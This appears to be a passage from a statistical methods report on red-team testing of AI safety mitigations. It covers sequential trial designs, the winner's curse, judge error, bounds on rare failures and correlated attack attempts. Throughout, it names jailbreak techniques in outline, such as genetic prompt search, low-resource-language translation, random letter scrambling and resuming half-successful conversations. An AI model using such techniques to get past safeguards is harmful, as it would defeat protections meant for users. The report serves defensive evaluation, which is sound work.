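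To separate a mitigation with a 7% attack success rate from one with 11%, at $\delta = 5\%$, the rule needs about 70,000 attacks on each (own calculation). It needs this many because its margin allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have and for checking the results after every attack. A red team would do better with a fixed budget. Even-Dar and colleagues also describe a version for known gaps between the arms, which runs the attacks in phases and drops the worst arm after each phase. This version eliminates arms as a drop-the-loser design does, but has no final test.

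An alternative to elimination is an upper-confidence-bound method, which directs each attack at the mitigation with the highest plausible blocking rate given its results so far. In simulations with six arms, Jamieson and Nowak found that this kind of method concentrated on the best arm early, whereas elimination gave little sign of the winner until late in the search.

All of these methods guarantee only a high probability of picking the best candidate. If three mitigations let through 40%, 45% and 50% of attacks, a successful search returns the one that lets through 40%. The guarantee also assumes that one candidate is strictly best. If all three are equally good, successive elimination will probably never stop unless the developer accepts any mitigation within some margin of the best.

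### How much an efficient search saves

Tolochinsky and colleagues reduce the number of model calls needed to find the best model by predicting answers that nobody has collected yet. Their method, PULSE, arranges a benchmark as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. It fills the empty cells using patterns in the rest, then uses each new real answer to correct for errors in the predictions, so that the estimates are right on average even if the predictions are poor. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard upper-confidence-bound method to reach a 95% chance of picking the best model. Treating the predictions as real answers did worse than using no predictions.

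A red team shouldn't expect savings like that. The main tests had 1,000 models in each search, results from older models to learn from, and a fixed set of questions. With only three new mitigations and attackers who invent prompts as they go, there is far less of a pattern to learn.

Zouhar and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which a system's chance of being evaluated next is proportional to one over its current rank. They replayed 37 translation contests with about 15 systems each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and the top places count most, the rule averaged 0.951, against 0.924 for equal effort on every system. The organisers of the 2026 contest used this kind of dynamic sampling live. But the advantage reversed when the easiest items came first and the analyst used plain averages, because the leading systems then faced harder items than the other systems did. A red team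 that starts with its easiest attacks would put its best mitigations at the same disadvantage.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute's tool, optstop, is for a different part of the search, deciding when to stop attacking a given mitigation. Pilditch uses a Bayesian model in which each prompt has its own success rate but prompts in a group share information, so a few results on one prompt don't produce an extreme estimate. The tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the group's average rate, a range that contains the rate with 97% probability if the model is right. It stops once that interval is less than five percentage points wide, or once more data barely narrow it. For independent attacks, meeting the first condition would take about 800 attempts at a success rate of 12% and about 490 at 7% (own calculation).

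Rates near zero need more care, because a run of failures can narrow the interval before a rare success appears. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. In one simulation, the tool without this adjustment stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7%, when the true rate was 0.65%. With the adjustment, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The default threshold may be too low for safeguards, because Anthropic's improved browsing safeguards, at 1.4%, would not have triggered the adjustment.

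A Bayesian interval is not enough to certify a mitigation. Bayesians argue that peeking needs no penalty, because a posterior distribution depends on the data and the prior and not on the reason for stopping. In one set of simulations, however, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The tool also analyses each group separately, so if each mitigation is its own group, the calculation doesn't account for the developer choosing the best-looking one.

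### The winner's curse and its correction

The winner's curse grows with the number of candidates. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated its size for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking of three options appears 0.85 standard errors better than it is, and the best-looking of ten appears 1.54 standard errors better. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces these figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

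This is why the best of three 12% mitigations shows only about 10% after the first round of the running example. The average bias is

$$0.85 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{206}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. With ten candidates it would be 3.5 points. If the true rates are 7%, 11% and 11%, it falls to about 0.7 points, because the best-looking mitigation is then usually the best one (own calculations).

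More attacks reduce the bias, but the early ones cause most of it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, with equally good candidates, the first fraction $\alpha$ of the observations generates a fraction $\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the total bias. The first of three equal rounds therefore accounts for 58% of it.

Drop-the-loser trials have the same problem. In *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022) explain that these trials overestimate the effects of the arms they keep and underestimate the effects of the arms they drop. The bias tends to be largest when the arms are equally effective. Corrections exist but are rarely used. Of 22 multi-arm multi-stage trials that Robertson and colleagues reviewed, two reported an adjusted estimate.

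The simplest correction is to use only data from after the last selection. If mitigation A goes through all three rounds of the running example, attacks succeed 13, 16 and 14 times. The pooled estimate is 43 of 618, or 7.0%, give or take 2.0 points. The last round alone gives 14 of 206, or 6.8%, give or take 3.4 points (own calculation). The last-round estimate has no selection bias but is much less precise. A more efficient estimator averages the last-round estimate over all the ways the trial could have reached the same overall result with the same selections. This recovers some of the information in the earlier rounds without bringing back the bias. Robertson and colleagues advise against using late data alone, which they call inefficient and potentially unethical because it discards patients' results. The ethical concern does not apply to a red team that discards automated attacks, but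 the inefficiency remains.

Which correction to use depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose mitigation B lets through 6% of attacks in the search, its true rate is 8%, and a rival's true rate is 7%. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, would separate three quantities:

- B's estimate is two points better than B's true rate. This is the selective winner's curse.
- B's estimate is one point better than the true rate of the best candidate. This is the global winner's curse.
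- Deploying B instead of the rival costs one point of protection. This is the regret, and it always equals the first quantity minus the second.

A declaration of safety is about B, so the selective curse is the one to remove. One method is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the data in half, picks a winner on one half, estimates its rate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting removed the curse best when the candidates were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one candidate was far ahead. They warn that corrections increase the variance, sometimes so much that the developer can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

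Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true rates at which a developer's past candidates let attacks through varied around 12%, with a standard deviation of two points, and a new candidate lets through 6.3% of 206 attacks, the best estimate of its true rate is about 9.5% (own calculation). This removes the winner's curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from. For developers who want an interval instead of a single figure, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) constructs one that stays valid for the selected winner.

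If the chosen mitigation gets a fresh test, the final claim needs no correction for selection bias. Nobody used the new results to choose the mitigation, so its observed rate in that test is an unbiased estimate.

### The price of a fresh test

To detect a fall from 12% to 7% with 90% power at the one-sided 2.5% level, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.960+1.282)^2\,(0.12\times0.88 + 0.07\times0.93)}{(0.12-0.07)^2} \approx 717$$

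attempts per arm, or 1,434 for the winner and the current safeguard together. One round of 206 attacks on each of the three mitigations would bring the total to 2,052. But if the other two have rates of 11%, that single round picks the best mitigation only 86% of the time, so the whole procedure succeeds about 78% of the time (own calculations).

A fair comparison sets the overall chance of success at 90% for every design and uses the same binomial variances throughout. With those variances, the published drop-the-loser sample sizes are too small.

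| Design | Family-wise error rate | Maximum attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-the-loser, pairwise boundaries | about 5.7% | 2,400 |
| Drop-the-loser, one final test at 2.30 | 2.5% | 2,700 |
| Drop-the-loser, Bonferroni boundaries | about 2% | 2,900 |
| Search, then fresh test | 2.5% | 2,800 |

The figures in the table are this report's own calculations. The search in the last row runs 210 attacks on each of the three mitigations, drops one, runs 210 more on each of the remaining two and picks the better one. The fresh test then needs about 870 attacks per arm, because it needs extra power to compensate for the search occasionally picking the wrong mitigation.

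Reusing the earlier rounds saves surprisingly few attempts. The search includes no attacks on the current safeguard, and results on the losing mitigations don't help the final comparison under any design. A fresh test therefore discards only the 420 attempts on the winner, and discarding them lets it use the ordinary threshold of 1.96. It needs about 400 more attempts than a design that reuses the data if the developer accepts pairwise control, or about 100 more if the developer needs family-wise control. Those 100 extra attempts seem a small burden for the freedom to patch mitigations during the search. Adding O'Brien-Fleming interim looks to the fresh round would also cut its average length by about a fifth when the winner works.

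The drawback of separating the steps stays small only if the developer tests once. After a failure, the developer will be tempted to improve the mitigation and order a fresh round. Each round has a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective mitigation, so four attempts would raise the overall chance to almost 10% (own calculation). A developer that expects to retry has to divide the 2.5% among the attempts in advance.

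### Whether the attacks are still fresh

Attacks stop being fresh once the developer has tuned a mitigation against them. New prompts from the same attackers protect against a lucky run, because the random errors are new. They don't correct for the tuning, since a mitigation built to stop one team's tricks will stop that team's next 700 prompts too.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the type of attack. One safeguard let through 3% of attacks from a genetic search, a program that repeatedly alters and recombines prompts. It let through 19% of attacks written by a language model, even though there were typically only 24 candidate prompts per target instead of 720. The other safeguards were mostly weaker against the genetic search. A developer who used only the genetic search would have picked the safeguard most sensitive to the choice of attack,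 and testing it on a fresh batch from the same program would have confirmed the 3%.

The reply is to hold out attackers as well as attacks. Before the search begins, the developer sets aside a second team that sees neither the candidates nor the first team's transcripts. In the fresh round, this team would attack both the frozen winner and the current safeguard. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a similar separation for automated attacks, building each defence with one set of jailbreak data and evaluating it on another.

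Using held-out attackers addresses the concern that a mitigation was tuned to the attacks used to select it, but the results still apply only to the kinds of attack those attackers use. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes held-out attacks, which test whether a defence generalises across a declared distribution, from adaptive re-attack, which tests whether the defence has changed where the system is vulnerable. A second team that only runs a prepared list of attacks is doing held-out testing. For adaptive re-attack, the team needs time to study the frozen mitigation, and the developer should set that time in advance, because ending the study period after a day with few findings would favour the mitigation.

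Skilled attackers are scarce, and keeping half of them out of the search weakens it. The search may then settle on a mitigation that the held-out half could have broken early on. A held-out team can also give only one verdict. If the winner fails and the developer reads the transcripts to find out why, the next version will be tuned against that team too, and certifying it will require a third team.

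## The view that red-team results cannot support a declaration of safety

Planned boundaries, e-processes and fresh tests all guard against being misled by chance variation in an attack success rate. Some researchers doubt that this rate measures safety. If it doesn't, then even if the developer strictly maintains an error rate of 2.5%, that limits false conclusions about the attack success rate but not about safety.

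### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates often gives no sound basis for saying that one system is safer than another. They say a valid comparison needs both conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately. To check either condition, the evaluator has to write down the success criterion, the range of attacks and the attackers' resources.

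One published comparison fails the first condition because it scores a new jailbreak on the best of 392 attempts and an older one on a single attempt, reporting success rates of 89% and 31%. Repetition alone can produce most of such a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though with a different judge.

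The second condition fails when the requests are harmless or the judge is unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that one test set lists as forbidden political activity and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. They also show that a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems can report attack success rates of 46% and 60% when both true rates are 50%.

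Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the scoring rule can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model had to find the answer specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers, one model had merely translated the request back into English. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks, with one falling from 64% to 16% and the other rising from 32% to 66%. They tested only 50 requests and claim no statistical significance, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is hard to attribute to chance.

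A staged comparison of mitigations avoids much of this, because the same team attacks every arm with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule. The judge can still bias the comparison, since mitigations change what the responses look like. Suppose the current safeguard produces long, hedged refusals, and the judge wrongly counts 7% of failed attacks against it as successes. The candidate is a filter with a stock refusal, and the judge makes the same error on only 2% of failed attacks. If both let through 12% of attacks and the judge recognises 90% of real successes, their measured rates will be about 17% and 12.6%. After 618 attempts per arm, the candidate would pass the final O'Brien-Fleming boundary more than half the time, although it is no better than the current safeguard (own calculation). No stopping rule corrects this bias, and a larger sample makes the false declaration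 more likely.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. Doing this in a drop-the-loser test would require people to grade a random sample of responses from every arm, preferably before the red team drops any arm.

### Red-teaming as security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reviews 104 research papers and six public red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Claude 2. It finds no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to report. Some testers with little time focused on risks where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so risks that were harder to elicit may have gone untested. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model.

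Feffer and colleagues argue that gestures towards red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater". They still see value in red-teaming exercises, which they call "necessary but perhaps insufficient tests of safety". In every exercise, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

They want a red team to state beforehand which version of the system it will attack, what threat it is testing, how much risk is acceptable and how it will judge success. Afterwards, it should report at least the resources it used, whether it met its goals, what mitigations followed and what other evaluations the system went through. The exercises they reviewed are several years old, and some recent reports are better. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, published the number of queries for each version of Anthropic's classifiers and a definition of a high-risk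 vulnerability.

With a drop-the-loser plan, evaluators would have to settle some of these questions early, because they can't calculate the stopping boundaries without a success criterion and a sample size. But they could still use weak attackers or choose the threat badly.

### What a clean result is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) accepts the criticisms of red-team statistics but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. She proposes calculating an evaluation's evidential ceiling, which is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a system is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget.

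For a clean result, in which every attack fails, the calculation is short. Let $p_u$ be an unsafe attack success rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one. A single attack fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent attacks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The likelihood ratio compares this probability under the two rates:

$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{(1-p_u)^n}{(1-p_s)^n} = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

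Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. With 520 attacks, the size of the popular AdvBench set of harmful requests, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.07. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the unsafe one a 7% chance. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, and that chance would only fall from 50% to 44%.

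A clean result also sets an upper bound on the rate. Solving $(1-p)^{520} = 0.05$ gives $p = 0.57\%$, so a system with any higher rate would pass all 520 trials less than 5% of the time. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass with probability

$$0.999^{520} = 0.594,$$

or 59.4%. Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 trials to cut this below 5%. If a success rate of 0.1% is unacceptable, a clean run of 520 is therefore no reason to declare the system safe.

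The bound also applies only to a single attempt, and attackers can try again. At a rate of 0.57%, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 68% of the time (own calculation). For attacks with several steps, the strength of the evidence from a clean record depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps in order and has failed all ten tests at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. A jailbreaker who can save a half-successful conversation and resume from it is closer to the second case.

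### Attacks that beat every system

A red team might try to get more from each trial by using its hardest attacks. Kaur shows why this can fail. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The discrimination of the procedure is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|,$$

which is the evidence from one failed trial, measured in bits. Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

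If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its $\kappa$ is 3.17, and one failure to break a system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Matching this would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts if the unsafe rate per prompt were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%. If the procedure breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, $\kappa$ falls to 0.58. If it breaks 90% of both kinds, $\kappa$ is zero, because success and failure are each as likely against an unsafe system as against an acceptable one.

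Such an attack could have the highest success rate in the red team's collection, so a developer that chose attacks by success rate would pick it. It would also make the arms of a drop-the-loser test harder to rank. Suppose half of all attempts used an attack that succeeded 90% of the time against every arm. If the other attempts succeeded 12% of the time against one safeguard and 7% against another, the expected gap between the two would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5. Detecting the smaller gap from the pooled results would take at least four times as many attempts (own calculation).

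Kaur recommends estimating $q_1$ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. A red team could attack a deliberately weakened safeguard for the same purpose. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### What rare successes do to the trial designs

The running example has plenty of successes to count. Many current safeguards don't, and Anthropic's later test of Claude Cowork recorded none at all against three models. At rates like these, a first round of 206 attempts can hardly rank anything. For two mitigations with true rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the probability that neither lets through a single attack is

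$$0.999^{206} \times 0.995^{206} = 0.814 \times 0.356 = 0.29.$$

The two mitigations tie about 35% of the time, counting ties at one or more successful attacks as well as ties at zero. The worse mitigation records fewer successful attacks another 7% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the red team will drop the better mitigation in about a quarter of first rounds, even though the other lets through five times as many attacks. With a third mitigation that also has a rate of 0.5%, each of the three records zero or one successful attack in about half of first rounds (own calculations).

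The normal approximation is unreliable with small counts and can produce a false positive. Suppose four of 206 attacks succeed against the current safeguard and none against the candidate. The usual formula gives a z of 2.01, which passes the threshold of 1.96. But if the two safeguards were equally good, all four successes would fall on the current one about 6% of the time, well above the 2.5% that the threshold implies (own calculation). The standard confidence interval does even worse with no successes, because its width is zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals for proportions near 0 or 1. For zero successes in 206 attempts, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.8% (own calculation).

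An exact test avoids the false alarm but can't make up for a lack of evidence. After 618 attempts per arm, a candidate that has blocked every attack passes the final O'Brien-Fleming boundary only if at least six attacks have succeeded against the current safeguard. If the current safeguard's true attack success rate is 0.5%, this happens in only about 9% of experiments, so a perfect mitigation would fail more than 90% of the time (own calculations).

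A test against a fixed threshold is more practical, since it doesn't need the current safeguard to fail. The developer can build the boundary directly from binomial probabilities. For the claim that one mitigation, named in advance, has a rate below 1%, the calculation assumes a true rate of exactly 1% and goes through the looks in order:

1. After 206 attempts, a clean record has a probability of 12.6%. Even the best possible result is too weak, so the developer can't declare success at this look.
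2. After 412 attempts, a clean record has a probability of 1.6%. The developer can allow a declaration here.
3. After 618 attempts, the developer can also allow one success in total. The new ways to pass require one success in the first 412 attempts and none in the last 206, which adds 0.8%.

The total error rate is 2.4%, within the permitted 2.5%. A mitigation that truly lets through 0.1% of attacks would pass about 88% of the time, and one that lets through 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. If the developer divides the permitted error among three mitigations, the survivor must block all 618 attacks to pass. A mitigation with a true rate of 0.1% would do so only 54% of the time (own calculations).

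Automated testing can make better use of a fixed budget. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial responses that look more likely to end in a failure. In their experiments, this method estimated rare failure rates more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling. But it samples from the model's outputs, and a red team also needs to know which prompts attackers will find.

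### Where comparisons remain informative

Developers can more easily support claims about common failures than about rare ones, because fewer attempts are needed. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent attempts, all unsuccessful, different claims require.

| Unsafe rate | Attempts to keep false passes below 5% | Attempts to cut the odds of this rate tenfold, against half the rate |
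|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest test set Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support both claims at an unsafe rate of 1% but neither at 0.1%. If a developer can make at most 100,000 attempts, a clean result can at least halve the odds only when the unsafe rate is above about 0.0014%. Below that rate, she argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim to know which dangerous capabilities fall below it.

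Comparing two systems takes more data than bounding the rate of one. She calculates that distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per arm for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level. With the running example's stricter standards of 90% power and the 2.5% level, it would take about 6,250 per arm, compared with 717 to distinguish 12% from 7% (own calculation).

Judge error further raises the lowest safety threshold that a test can certify. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for this error. People grade a small sample to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates. The evaluator uses those rates to convert the safety threshold into the share of responses the judge would be expected to flag, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge. The paper's main illustration has a threshold of 25%, with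 100 human grades and 10,000 from the judge. With the same sample sizes, a threshold of 1% and a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a system would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 1.5% of its responses (own calculation). A perfectly safe system would almost certainly fail, because the judge would flag 5% of its responses on average.

Relative comparisons can still be valid with a poor judge if its errors are the same in every arm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) rely partly on this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Their automated judge missed 16.4% of the responses that people had graded harmful and flagged 37.9% of those graded harmless. They warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade eight models against a common reference.

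In their results, the judge flagged 18.65% of all responses under attack, which could hardly happen if it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the graded sample, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have differed between models. Even if the judge had the graded sample's error rates in every arm, true rates of 12% and 7% would appear as about 43% and 41%, and the required sample would rise from 717 attempts per arm to about 9,800 (own calculation).

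The comparison in the running example is therefore quite feasible if people check the judge's accuracy in each arm. But for a mitigation against a failure that already occurs in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, 618 attempts without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 0.48% (own calculation), which the developer had good reason to believe before testing.

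## Whether attack attempts count as independent evidence

The bound of 0.48%, like nearly every other number in the running example, is calculated as if the attack attempts were independent. In red-teaming they often aren't, unlike patients in a drug trial, where one patient's recovery has little bearing on the next patient's. If ten people made the 618 attempts, or a program produced them by rewording thirty prompts, the fact that no attack succeeded is much weaker evidence than it would be if the attempts were independent.

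Attack attempts can have similar results for several reasons. A skilled red-teamer has a better chance than a novice on every attempt. Variants of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, since a classifier that detects a role-play trick will probably detect other versions of it. Repeated samples of one prompt share that prompt's strengths. All the attempts may also pass through the same attack software and automated judge, so one fault can affect every result. For example, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a well-known attack program broke one model on 91% of prompts when they handled an invisible space character correctly, and on 63% when they didn't.

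Test questions written from the same template can provide much less information than their number suggests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. A model's results on questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9, so several thousand questions provide only as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. The three leading models are too close for the benchmark to separate.

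### The design effect

Suppose each red-teamer makes $m$ attempts on a mitigation, each result has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results from the same person have a correlation of $r$. The variance of that person's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

If the $m$ attempts were independent, the variance of their sum would be $m\sigma^2$. Correlation multiplies this by $1+(m-1)r$, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The correlation $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between red-teamers, who are the clusters here.

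If each red-teamer makes 20 attempts and the correlation between attempts by the same red-teamer is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 206 attempts provide about as much information as 106 independent ones. At an average success rate of 12%, a correlation of 0.05 means that success rates vary between red-teamers with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points (own calculation). That much variation seems quite possible in a team that mixes experts and novices.

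If each arm has its own red-teamers, the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1.95}$, or 1.40. A final boundary of 2.00 then works like one of 1.43, with a one-sided error rate of about 7.6% instead of 2.3%. Over all three looks, the error rate rises from 2.5% to about 9%, assuming new red-teamers join for every round. With true rates of 7%, 11% and 11%, the red team would also drop the best mitigation at the first look about 5% of the time instead of 2% (own calculations).

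When red-teamers make different numbers of attempts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average number for $m$. This works if the numbers are similar, but it understates the design effect if one person makes about half the attempts. Suppose one of ten red-teamers makes 100 of the 206 attempts and the others make about 12 each. Using the average gives a design effect of 1.98, but the true figure is about 3.7 (own calculation).

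Correlation between attempts also weakens the evidence from a run without successes. Kaur points out that any positive correlation within clusters makes such a run more likely at a given true success rate. At a true rate of 1%, ten red-teamers who make 20 attempts each would record no successes 13% of the time if the attempts were independent, but about 25% of the time if the correlation were 0.05 (own calculation).

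### How much success varies between prompts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how unevenly jailbreaks succeed. They combined three automated attacks, two models and two judges, and for each combination made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. They then described the variation between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve fitted adequately in nine of the 12 combinations. If its parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, two attempts on the same request have a correlation of

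$$r = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

The fitted values imply correlations from 0.06 to 0.63. With ten attempts on each request, 206 attempts would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones at the lowest correlation and about 31 at the highest (own calculations).

When some requests nearly always work and others almost never do, an attacker gains less from repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds suffixes written by a trained model did better on the first attempt than one that scrambles letters at random. By the fifteenth attempt the scrambling attack was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffix attack.

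Whether this variation counts as sampling error depends on the claim. Differences between the requests add uncertainty to a claim about the requests that future attackers will bring, but not to a claim that a mitigation blocks these 159 requests, because that claim doesn't generalise to a wider population. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the general principle that an evaluator should choose clusters based on how they sample data and assign treatments, not on correlation alone.

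Published results can leave it unclear how often a model gives harmful responses. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that on four of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the four are prompts, not responses. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the share of harmful responses, even though responses are what users receive.

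A red team with automated attacks can largely avoid this problem by making one attempt on each of 206 different requests, provided the requests aren't all variants of a few templates. Repeated attempts on the same request are still useful for studying persistent attackers.

### When the same people attack every arm

If every red-teamer attacks both the current safeguard and the candidate, an unusually skilled person raises both attack success rates, and much of that skill cancels out in the comparison. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between one person's results on different arms. With $m$ attempts on each arm, the design effect for the difference becomes

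$$1+(m-1)r-m\,r_b.$$

If skill carries over fully, $r_b$ equals $r$ and the design effect is 0.95, so the ordinary test is slightly too strict. But skill may carry over only partly, because some people are particularly good at fooling classifiers and others at wearing down a model's trained refusals. If $r_b$ is 0.03 instead of 0.05, the design effect is 1.35, and the final boundary of 2.00 has an error of about 4% (own calculation). In this example, sharing red-teamers therefore removes most, but not all, of the excess error.

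How much independent evidence a set of answers provides depends on what is being compared. The 2,400 answers in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that language models name in their answers, are worth only 407 independent answers when comparing different sets of prompts. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answered the same prompts, so applying the usual design effect there would increase the estimated uncertainty when it should be reduced.

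Pairing helps only if the analyst uses it in the analysis. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One calculates a standard error from paired differences and adds a term for clusters. The other uses a model that gives each cluster its own baseline. The simple form of this model assumes the same correlation within every cluster, so if the two methods disagree, some clusters may be much more repetitive than others.

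*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for trials in which each cluster tries both treatments, warns that the correlation between a cluster's observations may depend on how far apart in time they are. A red-teamer who attacks the current safeguard in March and the candidate in June may have changed too much in between for their skill to cancel out of the comparison. Each red-teamer should attack all the arms within the same few days, with the order randomised for each person.

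### When red-teamers return each round

Suppose instead that each arm has its own ten red-teamers, who return for all three rounds. By the final look, each red-teamer has made about 60 attempts. If the correlation stays at 0.05, the design effect grows from 1.95 to 3.95, and a final boundary of 2.00 has an error rate of about 16% (own calculation).

Returning red-teamers' abilities also affect the results at every look, which raises the correlation between the first and last test statistics from the planned 0.58 to about 0.82. This alone would make the planned boundaries conservative, because looks that usually agree leave fewer separate chances for a false declaration. With correct standard errors, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries would have an overall error rate of about 2.3% instead of 2.5% (own calculations). This reduction is far too small to offset the wrong variance, which gives an error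 rate of 16%.

Each additional attempt by the same red-teamers adds less information. If $G$ red-teamers each make $m$ attempts on an arm, and attempts by the same person have correlation $r$, the effective number of attempts is $Gm/[1+(m-1)r]$, which approaches $G/r$ as $m$ grows. Ten red-teamers with a correlation of 0.05 therefore can't provide more information about an arm than 200 independent attempts would, however many attempts they make.

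If red-teamers drop out or make very uneven numbers of attempts, the simple formulas for the joint distribution of the looks may fail. Provost and Wahed (2026), in *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations*, estimate the covariances between looks from the data and use them to calculate the stopping boundaries, so the correlation structure doesn't have to be specified correctly. Their main derivation assumes that new groups with complete data arrive between looks, so it suits a team that recruits new red-teamers each round better than one that reuses the same ten.

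### Judge error that differs between mitigations

Correlated attempts make the estimated difference seem more precise than it is, but the estimate is still right on average. A judge that errs more often on one arm biases the estimate. The earlier example of hedged and stock refusals involved false alarms, but missed successes can have the same effect.

Suppose a training change makes the model's harmful answers more roundabout, so the judge recognises 70% of them instead of 90%. If the true rate of harmful answers is 12% in both arms and the false positive rates are equal, the candidate appears 2.4 percentage points better. With a false positive rate of 2%, the candidate would pass the final boundary about 25% of the time with 618 attempts per arm, and about 75% of the time with four times as many (own calculation).

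Differences of this size are plausible. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Without human verdicts, they couldn't tell which judge was closer to the truth, but at least one must have been wrong wherever the two disagreed.

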